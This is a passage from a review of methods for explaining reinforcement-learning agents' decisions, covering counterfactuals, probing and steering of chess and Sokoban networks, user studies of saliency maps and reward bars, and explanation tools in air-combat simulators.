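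Druce and colleagues illustrate the problem of choosing among counterfactuals with an example from philosophy. Some flowers died because nobody watered them. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, and they would also have lived if the Queen of England had. Both statements are true, but people give only the first as the reason, presumably because watering was the gardener's job. The causal facts are the same for both, so a program given only those facts has no basis for leaving out the Queen. Druce and colleagues conclude that ranking counterfactuals automatically is still an open research problem.

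Suppose any one of three changes would have made the unit in the battle example go around the flank: two more enemy tanks, 10% more fuel for the unit, or fog hiding the route. A commander who hears about the tanks will think the agent judged the enemy to be weak. One who hears about the fuel will blame the supply officers. Both explanations are true, but the commanders will draw different lessons from them for the next mission.

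Most methods choose the smallest change, but the choice then depends on how "small" is defined. There is no natural way to compare a change of two tanks with a change of 10% of a tank of fuel. Measured in pixels, deleting a shot from an Atari screen is a much smaller change than moving a ship, although the shot may matter more to the player. Olson and colleagues measure distance in the agent's internal state, which users cannot see. Many actions produced no visible change, so they chose to ask about the one with the largest internal change. They applied this rule automatically rather than hand-picking examples, but it still determined what people saw.

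The best ranking of conditions depends on what the explanation is for. It should favor conditions that the staff can change, such as fuel, if the reader is preparing the next mission, but conditions that are likely to occur, such as fog, if the reader is deciding whether the agent is safe to use, even though nobody can control them.

Contrastive explanations also depend on the choice of alternative, because almost any plan looks sensible beside a terrible one. A fair comparison uses the best plan the agent rejected, or the one the commander would have chosen.

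### Strategy games and long plans

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual methods for agents have been limited to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. In a long plan, the alternative may be a whole strategy, and its effects may appear many moves later. Much recent work therefore simulates or searches through sequences of actions.

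Kim and colleagues' *TalkToAgent* lets users ask about three kinds of alternative: a different action at one moment, a different style of behaviour described in words, and an entirely different policy. The program simulates the alternative and compares the later states and rewards. The third kind is closest to comparing two courses of action. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for a changed sequence of actions that would have led to a better outcome. Such a sequence can show how to improve a plan, but not why the agent chose the original one.

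A language model can also select which alternatives to simulate. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), the model queries a traffic simulator over several rounds, for example by removing a vehicle, and then explains why a self-driving car behaved as it did. Most models stopped querying without being told to, after about five rounds on average. DeepSeek-V3, which failed to use these queries, gave the least correct explanations. Llama 3.3-70B sometimes went on to remove an unrelated vehicle and then based its whole explanation on that last result. An explanation can therefore be misleading even when the simulation is accurate, if the model reports the wrong counterfactual.

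*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) generates several likely continuations after a chess engine's best move and after a weaker one. An explanation has to name a motif, such as a trapped bishop, that is present in the first group of positions and absent from the second. Each motif is a short program that returns true or false for any position, so a computer can test it on positions the language model has not seen. Some test positions come from a line that began with the best move but later lost the advantage. They look much like the good positions, so they expose motifs that merely describe the board. For instance, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true after the advantage was lost.

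A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the good positions, the bad ones and the lookalikes. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 directly for chess motifs, the average score was 3.1%. Their method has the model propose general motifs, keeps those that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones across 200,000 examples, and then selects the ones that fit the move. This raised the average score to 29.6% in chess, and from 15.9% to 31.4% in Go.

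These scores are still low. Answering at random would average about 35%, because guesses would usually get some positions right in each group. A motif tends to give the same answer for similar boards, so it often gets them all wrong and scores zero. Press and Golubev also state that they measure whether a motif separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning.

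The move and the explanation can also come from the same model. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connect a chess network to a small language model and train the combination, called QUEEN, to write an explanation followed by its move and the line of play it expects. In each round of training, the model analyses the positions after its most promising moves and combines the results into an explanation of why one move is better than the others. It then learns to produce such explanations directly. After seven rounds, QUEEN's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster in online blitz chess.

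These explanations are easier to check than most because they include an expected line of play, which a chess engine can test for soundness. Bhaskar and colleagues judge the explanations by the strength of the recommended moves, success on tactical puzzles, and another language model's rating of the text's coherence. None of these measures shows whether the stated reasons determined the move. QUEEN writes its reasons before its move, so a researcher could test this directly by reversing one of them, for example by stating that a sacrifice fails, and checking whether the model still plays it.

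## Whether the agent has a general reason to report

The methods described so far assume that a move has a reason people can state in terms of the game, such as avoiding an enemy. An agent may instead have memorised which way to turn at each point in a familiar game, in which case an explanation that mentions the enemy will be false, however good the method is.

### The agent that had learned a script

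Druce and colleagues ran into this problem during DARPA's programme. They had trained a DQN to play Amidar until it consistently finished all or most of the first level. It seemed to play cleverly, moving towards an enemy and then turning into a side street at the last moment. The team wanted counterfactual explanations of such moves, for example that the agent went west to avoid an enemy and would have kept going without the enemy there.

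Their program never produced sensible explanations, because the agent did not react consistently to the changed situations. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent instead of the program. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere in the maze. The score fell sharply every time. They concluded that the agent had memorised good choices for particular states and that its actions were "fundamentally unexplainable". They compared the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because the script calls for it and has no idea what to do in a scene the script doesn't cover.

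Two members of the team also worked on more detailed Amidar tests, which Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one test, they filled in one stretch of path before the game began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by about 90%. When they filled in several stretches or moved the player, the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had completed any path.

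A lower score could also mean that the changed game is harder. To check, Witty and colleagues trained a new agent on each version. The new agents earned 94% of the baseline reward with an extra stretch of path, 90% with the player moved, 77% with paths filled in and 74% with one enemy shifted along its loop. Those versions were clearly playable, so difficulty doesn't explain the original agent's collapse on them. With enemies removed, however, the new agent earned only 14%. That version was evidently hard to learn, so the original agent's drop there is weaker evidence of memorisation.

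The original agent's value estimates were also unreliable in the changed games. In ordinary play, their errors were small and roughly balanced around zero, but in the changed games the estimates were always higher than the reward the agent received. Explanations based on its Q-values would have been too optimistic just when the agent was about to fail.

"Fundamentally unexplainable" goes a little too far. "It has learned to turn here at this point in the game" is a true explanation, and a useful one, because it warns people not to expect the same skill elsewhere. A collapse in performance doesn't prove memorisation. The Pong agents that failed when the opponent's paddle disappeared may well have had a general rule that people didn't expect, which was to follow the paddle.

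### Which agents cope with change

Druce and colleagues then compared DQN with two other algorithms. In CoinRun, a game that generates many levels, they trained agents on up to 10,000 variants and tested them on new ones. After training on 10,000 variants, PPO succeeded on 90% of the new ones and DQN on 80%. In CartPole, they varied the starting position far more widely in the tests than in training. PPO kept the pole balanced for 500 steps in 92% of the tests and DQN in 82%.

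The third algorithm, MuZero, learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. Over 500 steps of CartPole it ranked between the other two, but it was the best at keeping the pole up for 50 steps or fewer. The team had set it to predict 50 steps ahead, because longer predictions needed too much computing power. For the same reason, they could not run it on CoinRun or Amidar, so its advantage was shown only on one very simple task.

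Varied training seems to matter at least as much as the algorithm. The CoinRun agents had seen thousands of levels, whereas the Amidar agent had always started from the same position. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent's reward in the changed versions of Amidar nearly doubled. Training for longer made the agent slightly worse at handling changes.

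People cope much better with this kind of change. Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 people practise an Atari game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and one of the 15 variations for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on 13 of the variations, while the standard agents usually scored lower. Agents that chose their moves with readable decision trees did better than most, losing less than 30% of their score on nine variations. But they still failed many of the gameplay changes, so a readable rule may be just as narrow as an unreadable one.

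### Reading a concept from the network

These tests show whether an agent copes with a change, but not how. Some researchers have looked for general concepts inside the network with a probe, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines as an auxiliary model trained after the main system is finished. They train it to predict something about the game from the network's internal activity.

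McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed for well over a hundred chess concepts. Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into 16,384 numbers, written $z$. For a concept with a numerical score, such as king safety, the probe is a weighted sum:

$$\hat c = w^{\top}z + b$$

The researchers chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat c$ matched the concept's score on 100,000 positions, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at or near zero. They then tested the probe on new positions. AlphaZero had learned only by playing against itself, yet a probe could predict the overall evaluation of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, with an $r^2$ above 0.75. (An $r^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.)

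A probe can also succeed when the network has done nothing useful, so McGrath and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. The count of each side's pieces was easy to predict from the board alone, so finding it inside the network is little evidence that the network did useful work. Checkmate threats by the opponent became easier to predict from one layer to the next. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network computes at least one move ahead, even without AlphaZero's separate search.

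They also stress that a probe finds a correlation and does not show that the network uses the concept. This could be misleading in Amidar, where the enemies' positions depend only on how long the game has been running. If an agent's network tracked only the time, a flexible enough probe could still locate every enemy, and the agent would appear to be watching the enemies even if it was just following a fixed sequence of actions.

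### Changing the network's activity

Stronger evidence comes from changing a network's activity and checking whether the move changes as predicted. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off the engine's search so that its network had to choose a move directly. At every layer, this network has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

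They used puzzles in which the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's second move will land should already matter when the network chooses the first move. For each puzzle, they made a second position with one small difference, such as an extra piece, that changed the best move. They ran the network on both positions, then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original run.

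Copying the numbers for that future square at layer 10 cut the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares cut the odds by a factor of about 1.7. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of the network's approximately 1.5 million attention weights to zero cut the odds by a factor of at least 4.5. That weight carried information from the future square back to the square of the first move.

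A probe also predicted where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Together, these results are good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to need it. They kept 22,500 puzzles out of 900,000, all ones that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a person would expect if its reason were "this line is better than that one".

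McGrath and colleagues point out that changing a network's activity may produce combinations of numbers that never occur in play, much like a black patch on an Atari screen. Copying numbers from a real, nearly identical position reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Plans in Sokoban

Model-free agents have no explicit plan to inspect, but some appear to learn to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Unlike a DQN, this agent has a memory and repeats its internal calculation three times before each move.

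Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

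They then tried to change the plan. Each probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$, such as "left" or "never". Adding those weights to the activity $g$ at a square should make the network treat that answer as part of its plan:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random weights of similar size instead.

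| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets, so a single successful steering experiment would prove little. The probe weights did better in every comparison, and by a wide margin at layer 3.

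Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan in an agent of the same design. Parts of its memory that they call path channels each represent a direction of movement and can be read without a probe. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Changing the path channels for the agent's own movement redirected it in 53.2% of cases, while using a probe did so in 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

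Their analysis also shows why the agent usually takes the shorter route in Sokoban. The network extends all routes a few squares at a time and usually settles on the shorter one because it connects the box to the target first. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, but the path channels do not record the length of a route, which contradicts the plausible explanation that the agent takes the shorter one to save points. The researchers used what they had learned to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

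Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed networks that simulate Breakout and Pong and altered their internal activity. The networks represented object positions, and shifting those representations changed the predicted game. This is evidence about learned simulators, which predict the next screen, not about how an agent picks its moves.

### A plan that does not decide the move

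Even a real plan may not explain what the agent does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activity of Leela's intermediate layers to the part of the network that chooses the move, to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the full network played something else. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the full network usually played a quiet move instead.

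When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles, they found similar but smaller effects. The network had computed the winning continuation, but its last layers increasingly favoured safe play. Changing the activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats made it solve 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

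The evidence suggests that the network made the losing move because it prefers safety, although Sandmann and colleagues do not know exactly how the network implements this preference. Someone who saw only the move might plausibly but wrongly say that the network had missed the checkmate. The winning line can be found inside the network, but it was not the reason for the move either.

### Testing the behaviour before asking for reasons

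Druce and colleagues debugged their explanation program before testing their agent, but testing the agent first would have saved them work. Removing an enemy and replaying the game requires only an editable simulator. Probing requires access to the network and thousands of labelled positions, and its results still need a further experiment.

The choice of which changes to test should depend on the explanations people hope to give. If the explanations will mention enemies, the tests should vary the number and position of the enemies. A new agent or a human player should try each changed game to check that it is still playable. If the agent's choices do not vary consistently with the changes, there is no point in asking for its reasons in those terms. The developers can retrain it on more varied situations or restrict it to the ones it knows.

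If the agent's choices do follow the changes, an explanation is worth seeking, but only for the range of situations tested. The reason it gives still needs a separate test. The Sokoban agent would pass a test of whether it prefers short routes on new levels, but the explanation that it does so to save points would still be wrong.

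## What people learn from the explanations

A faithful explanation does not help a reader who misunderstands it, so researchers have also tested explanations on people. They usually show one group the explanations and another only the game, then ask both groups to describe the agent, predict its next move or decide when to rely on it.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people recruited at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI, but 78% of participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. One group saw only the game and the score, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of the four quadrants the agent would attack before seeing its move and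 any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of concepts.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). To separate the two effects, Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and did the same for saliency maps. Reward bars improved the descriptions (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was marginal (p = 0.086).

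Part of the bars' advantage may come from how the researchers marked the descriptions. A description earned a quarter of the basic marks for mentioning that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as predictions of the agent's future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this goal, 36 had seen the bars. But the bars also taught people something less obvious, since only people who had seen them noticed that the agent was mistakenly averse to hitting its allies.

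The evidence for the saliency maps is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, and ten of them had seen the maps. About half of all participants had seen them, so a split at least this favourable to the maps would happen by chance about one time in seven. The researchers also told participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This description encourages people to read intentions into the map, the step that failed in the Breakout and Amidar tests.

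Neither kind of explanation reliably helped people predict the agent's moves. Their accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve during the session. For four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so they hardly needed help. For two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing.

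At three more decisions, the people who saw both explanations did worst and the people who saw none did best. At one of them, people could predict correctly by simply assuming the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, but some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

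Madumal and colleagues did find an improvement in prediction. They recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them into four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of an agent playing simplified StarCraft II. Those in the groups with explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

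| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 53% |
| Which variables the action is likely to increase | 8.97 | 56% |
| Causal, with individual game commands | 10.20 | 63% |
| Causal, without individual game commands | 10.90 | 68% |

People without explanations scored barely above 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time. The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the list of variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed ones were not significantly better than either.

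The explanations did not significantly affect how much people trusted the agent. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case higher trust would have been a bad result.

The better predictions do not show that people had learned the agent's reasons. The causal graph can predict a move correctly but be wrong about the reason for it, so a person who learns the graph can also predict the move correctly and be wrong about why the agent made it.

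### Judging what an agent cares about

An explanation of one move tells people little about how the agent usually plays. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines saliency maps with short clips of key moments. The program selects moments with a large gap between the best and second-best Q-values, leaving out any that are too similar to those already chosen. For the Enduro driver, the gap is 2 when there is a car ahead and 0.1 on a clear road, so the program would rank the moment with the car higher.

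In one study, researchers trained three Pac-Man agents. One received the game's usual rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The researchers recruited 133 people through Mechanical Turk and showed them five clips of each agent. The clips showed either key moments or random ones, with or without green saliency maps. Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus for choosing the better player.

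| Clips | Score for picking the important objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Key moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Key moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people key moments clearly helped them identify the important objects. It also helped them choose the better agent when no saliency maps were shown (p = 0.014). Adding saliency maps didn't significantly improve either score.

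The maps may even have made people worse at picking objects when they were shown with random moments. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. They had not planned that test, so this is only a hint. People who saw key moments with maps wrote slightly better descriptions of the agents' strategies, which is also only a hint of a benefit (p = 0.088). Many participants seem to have used the maps little, since they mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers.

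Septon and colleagues used a similar design with reward bars instead of saliency maps. After screening, they had 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants judged which one the agent prioritized or whether it prioritized neither. In both games, participants who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who did not. Without bars, participants shown key moments did better than those shown random moments in Pac-Man but not in the driving game. Among participants who saw bars, the choice of key or random moments made no overall difference.

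People without bars watched video clips, while people with bars saw still images, because the bars change from one moment to the next. The experiment therefore does not show whether adding bars to video clips would help.

Small differences in priorities remained hard to see. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Of the people shown bars from key moments, 55% ranked these two correctly, compared with 44% for bars from random moments, 26% for clips of key moments and 18% for clips of random moments. With three possible answers, guessing would give 33%. For the Pac-Man agent that preferred hunting ghosts, no group got above 31% on the hardest comparison.

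Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well, because the questions were about priorities, which the bars display. In Pac-Man, the researchers also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. Someone who read the bars correctly could therefore score well even if the agent never collected the rewards it expected.

### Describing an agent by its exceptions

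People often explain a plan by saying how it differs from one the listener already knows. An officer might describe a new plan as the usual one, except that one company crosses the river earlier. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tests whether such explanations make an agent's policy easier to understand.

Participants saw a 20-by-20 maze and a decision tree covering the agent's whole policy. A complete tree gave an action for every situation. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent differed from an imaginary player called Alice, and otherwise gave the instruction to do the same as Alice. Participants had memorised Alice's rule, which was to move up if the vertical position was below 10, move down otherwise, and stay put if the way was blocked. They then used the tree to predict the agent's move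 from a marked square.

People answered significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large, and when the complete tree was smaller than the contrastive one. They also rated small complete trees easier to use than the contrastive trees for the same policies. The contrastive trees had no significant advantage, even when they had about half as many end points as the complete ones. The researchers suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind takes extra effort.

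Narayanan and colleagues conclude that complete explanations are never worse at these sizes, but the evidence is weak. They recruited 87 people and excluded 36 for failing the practice questions, leaving 51. When only the contrastive tree was small, people answered correctly 92% of the time with it and 84% of the time with the complete tree. This difference was not significant, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a real advantage. The researchers also expect contrastive trees to do better against complete trees too large to fit on a screen, but they did not test this.

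The policies were randomly generated simple rules, not trained agents. The researchers kept only trees that matched these rules at least 99% of the time, so any difficulty came from reading the explanations rather than from errors in them. The experiment also compared only descriptions of a whole policy, not explanations of a single choice, such as the reward difference bars for the attack and the flank.

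### Working with an agent that has known faults

Druce and colleagues gave people a practical reason to understand an agent. In their StarCraft II game, participants could control all the units themselves or hand some over to an AI helper. The researchers designed the helpers to fail in about a third of the waves of enemies. One helper failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. It stopped attacking and just walked towards the enemy.

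Participants played alone, then with a helper, and then with the helper again after studying explanations of its actions generated by the team's causal model. The explanations improved their understanding of the helper and their results. People became better at choosing when to use it, and some found ways around its faults, such as using their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quadrant so that the helper would keep fighting.

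This is stronger evidence than a good description of the agent, because the researchers knew what triggered each failure, and a player with the wrong trigger in mind could not have avoided it so consistently. Practice could account for some of the gain, since every participant saw the explanations last, but Druce and colleagues did not find a significant improvement before the explanations, which counts against this. Their paper shows the gains only as graphs, and they published the full results separately.

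Some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it, saying it made no sense because a human would never fail in that way. Others invented human motives for the helper, such as fear of big enemies. One participant thought a helper was going for the biggest enemy, when it may only have been attacking the nearest one. Druce and colleagues think the participants, who had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, expected the helper to behave like the carefully designed opponents in commercial games.

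Changing these beliefs took a lot of supervision. Participants had to read explanations aloud and explain their meaning several times before they could explore on their own. The researchers also showed them sharply contrasting examples of good and bad play. A planner who only saw the same explanations on a screen might learn much less.

### After-Action Review for AI

Another way to help people use explanations is to give them a fixed procedure. The US Army developed the After-Action Review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader restates the objectives and asks what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why, and the group then agrees on what to do differently. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for one person who is assessing an agent. Their version has seven steps:

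1. A facilitator explains the game and how the assessment will work.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The assessor watches those rounds and describes what happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened and studies the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor decides whether to let the agent make such decisions and what should change.
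7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other parts of the game, the assessor sums up what went well and what did not.

In step 5, the agent's explanation replaces the account that soldiers give of their own actions in an Army review. In two small qualitative studies by Dodge and colleagues, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts about the agent.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) then tested the review procedure in a controlled experiment. The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and no training in AI. They watched an agent lose a game of Tug of War, the two-lane StarCraft II game, and looked for problems in its reasoning at two decisions. Both groups saw the same explanations, but a coin toss assigned 33 people to use the review procedure and 32 to work without it.

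Unlike a DQN, this agent searches ahead. It predicts the board after various purchases, estimates its chance of winning from each predicted position, and chooses accordingly. The explanation showed part of this search, so people could catch mistakes by comparing the predictions with the rules of the game. In one case, the agent predicted two new units from a building that can produce only one per round. In another, buying two marines instead of one cut its estimated chance of winning from over 99% to 0.1%.

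The two decisions contained ten such faults. The agent had produced all of them itself, but the researchers exaggerated some that people in early trials had rarely spotted.

| | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Precision of the reports | 18% | 12% |

The precision score compares the number of real faults a person found with the number of reports they made, so repeated reports of the same fault lower it. All three differences were significant, although the difference in precision was only just so (p = 0.046). More people found each of the ten faults with the review than without it. In the table, people using the review found about three times as many faults as people without it. Khanna and colleagues write that they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but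 this figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

The experiment does not show which part of the procedure helped. Both groups predicted the agent's next decision before watching it, so the prediction step cannot explain the difference. People using the review also had to say why the agent acted as it did and what they would change, and had to finish each part of the explanation before moving on. They could also label each problem. They spent significantly more time on the task, which may account for some of the gain. Those who used labels about AI, arithmetic or the game tended to find more faults, but this may be because people who understood the game better wrote better labels.

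Even with the review, people missed about three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had made them easier to find than usual. They told participants that the agent would lose, chose two decisions that contained faults, and hid most of the search tree. Participants could spend up to 40 minutes on each decision. A real assessor would also have to find the faulty decisions among the dozens in a game.

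In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extend the procedure to deal with this. The assessor first looks at charts of the whole game to find a turning point, such as a sudden fall in a base's health, then reviews the decisions around it, and finally opens the search tree. The paper illustrates the method with an imaginary user and does not report a test of whether it helps real users.

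### A false explanation might help just as much

None of these papers reports a comparison group that received plausible but false explanations, which would show how much of the benefit depends on the explanations being true. For example, half of the participants could see reward bars from another agent that made the same moves for different reasons. If they described and predicted the original agent as well as the other half did, the true bars would have taught participants nothing specific about its reasons. The review by Khanna and colleagues avoids part of this problem because the search tree contains predictions that the agent uses to choose its moves.

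People's ratings are even weaker evidence. In the driving study by Septon and colleagues, reward bars made people's answers more accurate but left their confidence and satisfaction unchanged. A developer who measured only satisfaction would have missed the improvement.

Most of the participants were students, online workers or people who play games for fun. Huber and colleagues had 19 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research. When choosing the better agent, those who saw saliency maps did better than those who did not, but only 17 of the 19 watched the videos for that task. Each group had only four or five people, so the result is little more than a reason to run a larger study.

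Knowing the game may not help either. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between experience of StarCraft II and success at predicting the agent, although their version differed from the standard game. In the study by Druce and colleagues, some experienced players rejected correct explanations because of their prior expectations. Military planners know their field far better than these players knew StarCraft II, and would also have firm ideas about what a sensible commander would do.

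The tasks were small partly because people need a lot of time to learn about an agent. Druce and colleagues first tried a more demanding StarCraft II scenario, in which participants would have had about an hour with the explanations. They concluded that an hour was too short to explain such an agent's many behaviours to a non-expert, and they recommend considering a simpler, less capable agent when people have to work with it.

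## Explanation tools in combat simulators and what they can justify

Developers have built several of these explanation methods into combat simulators. Some show the rewards an agent predicts, and others show where its units went or what it would have done in a different situation. The published accounts describe what the tools display and what the developers concluded from them, but rarely report tests of those conclusions.

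### Reward bars in a dogfight

The most detailed account is *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024), which applied reward decomposition to a DQN-based agent in a simulated dogfight. The arms company BAE Systems had funded a two-page forerunner, *Explainability of AI-Driven Air Combat Agent* (2023). When an earlier version of the team's agent fought a copy of itself from a symmetrical starting position, the two sides should have done equally well, but one side did better in some positions and the other in others.

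To make the new agent easier to explain, the researchers reduced the fight from three dimensions to two and gave the agent only nine actions, such as slowing down while turning right. They built the reward from three parts with a plain geometrical meaning:

| Reward | Pays most when | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming | The agent points straight at the target | 0.4 |
| Position | The agent is directly behind the target | 0.4 |
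| Distance | The target is at a suitable firing range | 0.2 |

A separate network estimates the future reward of each type.

In one snapshot, the target was ahead and within firing range, and the agent slowed down and turned right. The aiming and position bars were taller than the distance bar. Saldiran and colleagues concluded that the agent expected this action to point it at the target and keep it behind the target. But the bars for all the other actions were almost as tall, which surprised the researchers. They had expected a low score for speeding up and turning right because it would carry the aircraft in front of the target.

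Reward difference explanations subtract one action's bars from another's because a bar that is tall for every action reflects the situation and does not explain why the agent chose one action over another.

Saldiran and colleagues also found that the bars could change abruptly, which made them hard to follow during a fight. So they divided the possible positions into regions and averaged each reward's share of the total within each region. In the region they call neutral, where each aircraft faces away from the other, the position reward had the largest share. They took this to mean that the agent expected its actions to put it behind the target. But in this region the target already has its back to the agent, so the position reward is fairly high before the agent acts. Similarly, the aiming reward had the largest share in the head-on region, where the agent is already pointing within 45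 degrees of the target.

Comparing mirror images was more useful. Left and right make no difference in a dogfight, so the shares should be the same in mirrored regions, but they differed. The researchers then flew the agent from two mirrored starting positions against a target that flew straight. From one, the agent turned left, sped up and closed in, but from the other it turned right and never got close. Twenty seconds into the second flight, slowing down had the highest total, mainly because of the position reward, although the distance reward alone favoured speeding up. The bars helped locate a real fault in the agent, although flying from the two mirrored starts would have been enough to detect it.

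Because the agent chooses by the sum of these estimates, the bars are faithful to its choice. Saldiran and colleagues compare the estimates with the flight paths by eye, but they do not measure whether the agent later received the rewards it expected. When they contrast the bars with what a human operator would want, they supply the operator's opinion themselves.

In 2025, researchers used a related version of DQN to train another simulated fighter jet to decide when to engage while managing its resources. They explained its decisions using factual and counterfactual scenarios. Running an agent on an altered scenario comes closer to testing an explanation than a bar chart does, because the agent might not act as the explanation predicts.

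In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) study a harder problem, in which learning agents coordinate multiple aircraft. They adapt existing explanation methods to several combat scenarios and recommend the results for strategic planning and training military personnel. SUPSI, a Swiss university of applied sciences, announced that this line of research had won a best paper award at a NATO symposium. In their abstract, Selmonaj and colleagues promise insight into the agents' behaviour but mention no measure of faithfulness.

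### Maps of where the units went

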